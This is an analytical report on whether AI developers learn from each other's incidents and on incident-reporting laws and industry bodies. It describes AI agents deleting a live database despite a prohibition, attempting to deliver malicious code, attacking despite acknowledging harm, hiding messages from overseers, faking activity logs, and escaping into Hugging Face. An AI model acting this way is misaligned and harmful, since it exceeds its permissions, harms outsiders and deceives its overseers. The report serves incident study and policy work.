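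Wang and colleagues built offline copies of 96 publicly reported incidents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had forbidden changes. The copy of this incident gives an agent a bug to fix and software tests that wipe the live database. A matching control uses a temporary database instead. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistakes in 18 to 33 percent of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1 percent of control runs.

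These figures alone do not show that the developers failed to learn. The incidents run to October 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models, already existed in July, so its developer could not have learned from the later incidents before building it. Comparing older and newer models is more informative. On 63 of the copies, the five models caused harm in 15 to 35 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12 percent. Older or weaker models also caused harm on 23 of the copies on which none of the five did. Models seem to have improved, but this may be because they became more capable, not because their developers learned from particular incidents.

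The improvement is uneven. In copies of twelve published attacks on commercial products, in which attackers used hidden instructions to try to take over the agent, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. In copies of incidents without an attacker, they caused harm in 20 to 31 percent of runs. Yet 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use had no attacker. Developers may have concentrated on the attacks that security researchers publicize, much as pipeline operators concentrated on human error while other failures increased. Developers have also had less time to respond to incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026.

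Whether an incident repeated depended mostly on the situation. Differences between the copies explained 75 percent of the variation in how often models caused harm, and differences between models only 2 percent. This supports giving a rival's record a weight close to 1 on the scale used earlier, because if one developer's model misses a hazard, another's probably will too.

The AISI study found much larger differences between models. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise.

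| Developer | Model | Runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8 percent |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60 percent |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1 percent |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent |

The two studies measured different behaviour. Many of Wang and colleagues' copies test whether an agent notices an ordinary hazard, and current models from every developer often don't. AISI tested how far a model will go to finish a difficult task, which seems to vary more from model to model. A developer should therefore take a rival's accident very seriously if it happened because the rival's model overlooked a hazard. If the rival's model went too far to finish a task, the developer needs to test its own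 model before deciding how much the accident matters.

The evidence in the table is too weak to show that Anthropic learned from its own accidents and OpenAI did not. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer Anthropic models were better aligned or had recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic had also begun overhauling its training environments in April, before it knew about its intrusions, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to them.

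A cleaner test of vicarious learning would compare an older and a newer model from the same developer on its rivals' incidents:

effect = (fall in repeats of incidents disclosed before the newer model's training) − (fall in repeats of incidents disclosed afterwards)

Suppose the repeat rate falls from 30 to 10 percent for incidents disclosed before training, and from 30 to 20 percent for incidents disclosed afterwards. If the two sets are otherwise similar, general improvement explains 10 points of the larger fall, and the other 10 may be due to learning. Researchers would also have to vary the details of each incident, because a developer could train a model to pass one particular scenario.

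### Why the findings may not transfer

Managers and engineers decide whether to study a rival's accident at AI developers, as they do at railroads, which is a reason to expect the older findings to apply. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, compared 18 AI incidents with theories from criminology and safety science. They argue that theories about opportunities and organizational controls may transfer more easily than theories that depend on human emotion. Safety science, which includes older accounts of how warnings build up unrecognized, was among the closest matches. But they compared the incidents with the theories after the fact and could include only disclosed ones. They present the theories as plausible and do not claim to have tested them.

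Such a test is difficult because there are few developers, whereas Kim and colleagues followed thousands of banks. Suppose three out of six developers search their records after a rival's accident, and these are the three furthest from their aspiration levels. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so chance alone would produce this perfect result one time in 20. Any less perfect result would be very weak evidence. There are also few severe AI accidents to study, although minor incidents are plentiful.

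AI technology also changes quickly. Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse had nearly identical reactors, but the results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in AISI's test differed by a factor of 200. A lesson about one model's behavior may be out of date before a rival developer reads it, though a lesson about sealing a test environment should last longer.

Even the developer may be unable to explain what its model did. Anthropic had the records and the training data but could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its worst incident. Such reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on.

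Asking a model whether an attack would cause harm is not enough to tell whether it will attack. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of AISI's incident and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would cause harm, but it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

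Secrecy also makes it harder for AI developers to learn from each other's accidents. Many of the episodes under review in September were not public, and METR cannot rule out that companies have had much more severe incidents without reporting them. Published reports seldom include details that a rival would need, such as the model's exact version, its instructions or the conversation before the harmful step. When Wang and colleagues tested five models on copies of reported incidents, the models failed to reproduce the harm in 51 copies, and 11 of those needed a product detail that the report had left out.

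Organizations can share such details under agreed terms. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the unredacted records of AISI's incident, but the two organizations do not compete.

### Why AI developers might learn better

AI developers have detailed records of what their models did. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of them within weeks, whereas investigators needed two years just to find the fuselage of Air France Flight 447. Anthropic also published the record of its worst incident, so rivals can study it. But searches of these records can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did when it missed an intrusion.

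Unlike plane crash investigators, AI developers can also rerun an incident with one thing changed, which makes it easier to find the cause of a single event. Wang and colleagues took 208 runs in which a model had caused harm, restarted each from just before the harmful step, and changed one thing at a time. In 118 of the runs, they found a change that cut the chance of harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the harmful step was part of the assigned task and that the model had never seen the hazard.

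Rerunning the whole set on a new model costs between 54 cents and $47, so developers have little financial reason to skip it. Anthropic already tests its models in situations based on other companies' incidents as well as its own. The main weakness of these tests is that a model may behave differently when it detects a simulation.

Software fixes can be much faster than changes to physical equipment. English hospitals waited more than two decades for safer spinal connectors, while Anthropic was running a system to block escapes within about a month. Wang and colleagues tested a simple fix in situations where models had caused harm in at least 85 percent of runs, adding a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs, but other models still did so in up to 62 percent.

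However, somebody has to know about a hazard before they can write a warning. A quick repair can also end an investigation too soon, as it did when OpenAI rebuilt its crashed software store in early July.

Staff who move between developers could carry lessons that never appear in a report, much as inspectors on loan to INPO take ideas back to their own plants. This is the least certain of the advantages, because confidentiality agreements limit what people may tell a new employer, and the company they leave loses whatever they had not written down. Reruns of incidents could show whether such moves help. If they do, a developer that hires from a rival should then improve more on that rival's incidents than on other companies'.

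## Incident reporting and shared safety bodies for AI developers

Independent investigations, protected reports of near misses, tracked recommendations, peer inspections and penalties push airlines or nuclear plants to act on each other's accidents. AI developers have very little of this. California and the EU require them to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. But the reports go to officials and may never reach other developers.

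### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The two states' reporting criteria are otherwise the same, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's SB 315 also allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Its definitions closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

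As the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- Somebody gets into, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
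- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count in a test designed to bring out such deception.

The first three require actual harm. If thieves copied a developer's best model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. The fourth covers near misses, but only those that involve deception.

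| Law | Who receives the report | Do near misses count? | Does internal testing count? | Do other developers see the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Only some deception by models | Yes, except deception that the test was designed to bring out | At most through an anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California | At most through an anonymized yearly summary, from 2028 |
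| Illinois SB 315 | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Much as in California | Much as in California | Perhaps through published audit results, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Generally not | OpenAI reported one such case | The rules do not require routine sharing |

The short deadlines also lead to reports with little detail. In New York and California, a report only has to include the incident's date, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend the report but does not have to. Anthropic took about six weeks to correct its first explanation of its 2026 incidents, and under these laws it could have left the uncorrected version on file. New York's new office can write rules requiring further information after a critical incident, according to the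 law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED says this was because nobody died or suffered catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

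The second reason is weaker than it looks. The law exempts deception from reporting only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. During the test, the models left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on whether the behavior showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable people could disagree about that. The developer makes that judgment first, so a developer that doesn't want to report can often find an argument for staying silent.

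Other developers would have learned very little even from a mandatory report. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on July 20, so its report would have been due by August 4. California exempts such reports from its public records law. The first yearly summary is due in January 2027, more than five months after the break-in, and will combine incidents and leave out names. No state law had required OpenAI to describe the break-in publicly, but it did, and Anthropic started its search two days later.

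OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organization GovAI. The EU therefore had more information than California, but no routine way to pass it on. EU rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely.

### The GovAI brief

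Kara makes seven recommendations, and the 2026 incidents illustrate the need for most of them.

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | In May, OpenAI staff noticed forbidden messages and internet access, which seem to fall below the reporting thresholds |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Most of the known break-ins happened during tests |
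| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided whom to let in and what they could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose models were responsible |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Anthropic needed its models' original records to correct its diagnosis |
| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI after it disclosed the break-in |
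| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Irregular, whose tests had gone wrong, is a main source for the claim that the problem is solved |

Independent investigation is probably the most important of these. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI let them. According to Mission Local, they could study the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked, which are among the first things an air accident investigator would look at.

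In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. But some proposals made before the Hugging Face break-in would not have covered it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, but its reporting duties would begin only after a developer deploys a model. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

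Three of Kara's recommendations would change whether it pays to report. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Reporting it costs C in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer stays silent, there is a chance q that the authorities find out, and it then pays C and a fine F. Reporting is cheaper if:

C < q(F + C), or C < qF / (1 − q)

New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. If the authorities discover one hidden incident in ten, a developer saves money by reporting only if reporting costs it less than about $110,000. If they discover nine in ten, that threshold rises to $9 million. Better tracing and records raise the chance of discovery, and legal protection lowers the cost of reporting, so these measures could achieve more than a larger fine. These figures assume that customers punish a cover-up no more than an honest report. If they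 punish it more, developers have a stronger reason to report.

Governments have not yet acted on most of this. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

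### Audits and fines

None of Kara's seven recommendations calls for peer inspection or heavier penalties. Illinois comes closest to requiring inspection, with a law the governor signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, and developers will have to publish some information about the results.

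According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditors will assess whether developers comply with Illinois's law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that California's law, one of the models for Illinois's, sets no specific safety standard and only requires developers to explain what they do. An Illinois auditor may therefore mostly check whether a developer keeps its own promises. This resembles the outside certification of Responsible Care, which had no measurable effect on accidents. By contrast, the AI equivalent of INPO's inspectors would be engineers on loan from rival developers.

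Fines are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a liable company's yearly revenue, since the fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Later violations can cost up to $3 million. A developer can be fined for hiding an incident, making false statements or breaking its own safety rules. A developer that reports a serious incident and then repeats it might pay nothing if it followed its own rules.

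### Voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a way for developers to warn each other. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and six have tried it out: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, they exchange information about flaws in models and safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities such as hacking and acting autonomously. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security.

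The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements, but does not describe any. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how companies were using the agreement, and the events of 2026 don't make this clear either. Escaped models that hack other companies fall within the agreement's scope, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all members. Yet Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its search, and the warning about faulty tests came from Irregular. The Forum may have passed on other warnings privately, though it could hardly have passed on the ones that OpenAI itself missed in May.

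Kara wants developers to be required to report near misses, while the Forum thinks voluntary sharing usually works better for them, because broad legal duties produce too many reports and make companies reluctant to share anything. Aviation partly supports the Forum's view, since pilots report to NASA voluntarily, but they get legal protection for doing so and NASA is not a competitor. Google's incidents support Kara's view, because the company confirmed them only after a newspaper uncovered them. OpenAI has since become more open about its models' misbehaviour. On September 16 it introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour, and published six reports.

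Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a standards body. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks began before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

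It is not yet public whether this body would inspect or penalize its members. If it only publishes standards, it will resemble Responsible Care in its early years. Even INPO needed the nuclear regulator to shut the Peach Bottom plant, and a standards body for AI would have no equivalent regulator to rely on.

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong modeled the proposal on aviation. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong wants to include near misses that existing reporting duties don't cover. He also notes that governments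 and businesses run into failures when they use AI, so reports need not come only from developers.

The pilot was still a proposal at the end of October. It could reveal patterns that no single country would see, but developers would benefit only if the governments passed the lessons on to them. Under Narayan's plan for the American states, New York could share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Those reports would also reach only officials, not developers.

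### Objections

Antitrust law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an exemption to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption anyway, for sharing information about subjects such as loss of control and cyber threats. A person familiar with the bill said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but in September Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI proposal by the end of the year.

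The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Telling a rival that a test environment leaked is unlikely to hurt customers, but agreeing to delay new models or to cut off a developer that fails an inspection might well hurt them. Antitrust law is therefore a weak objection to shared incident reports and a stronger one to a private body with real penalties. A government could impose such penalties itself.

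A detailed report could help attackers by describing a flaw they can exploit, or help rivals by revealing how a company trains its models. The state laws keep reports confidential for this reason, but that also prevents other developers from learning from them. Developers often need very little detail to learn the lesson, as Anthropic's search showed. Advice to check whether sealed tests had reached the internet would not have helped attackers.

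Explaining why a model misbehaved can require extensive information, including training records that no company would give a rival. An agency could study those records in confidence and publish only a recommendation. Removing names offers less protection than in aviation because there are so few AI developers that readers could often guess which one had the incident.

**Capture by the largest firms.** The Forum's agreement and the planned standards body both come from leading developers, which could write rules that suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. Government offices can also be captured, because they need the same small group of experts as the developers do. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the California office that receives incident reports. In New York, large developers will also pay for the office that oversees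 them.

An outside body that lacks industry expertise may not understand the incident reports it reads. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on the industry and still put pressure on weak plants. The safeguards that seem to matter most are a regulator that can act alone and investigators who publish what they find. The planned standards body would not have such a regulator, and nobody has said whether it would have investigators who publish.

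Incident reports may go unanalysed if the agencies that receive them lack staff. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general added a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

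Adding near misses would greatly increase the workload unless the law defines them narrowly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm, and notes that experts have not agreed on a definition. Agreement can take years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks.

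Anthropic's search shows how much the definition matters. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which would take about 460 people a year to review at five minutes per record. After further review, four serious incidents remained, which one investigator could begin to study. If developers filter the records and report only what is left, even a small office can keep up, though it depends on their judgment about what to leave out. The office could check that judgment by drawing its own random sample of the discarded records, but it would miss most of the rarest events, as Anthropic's sampling did before July.
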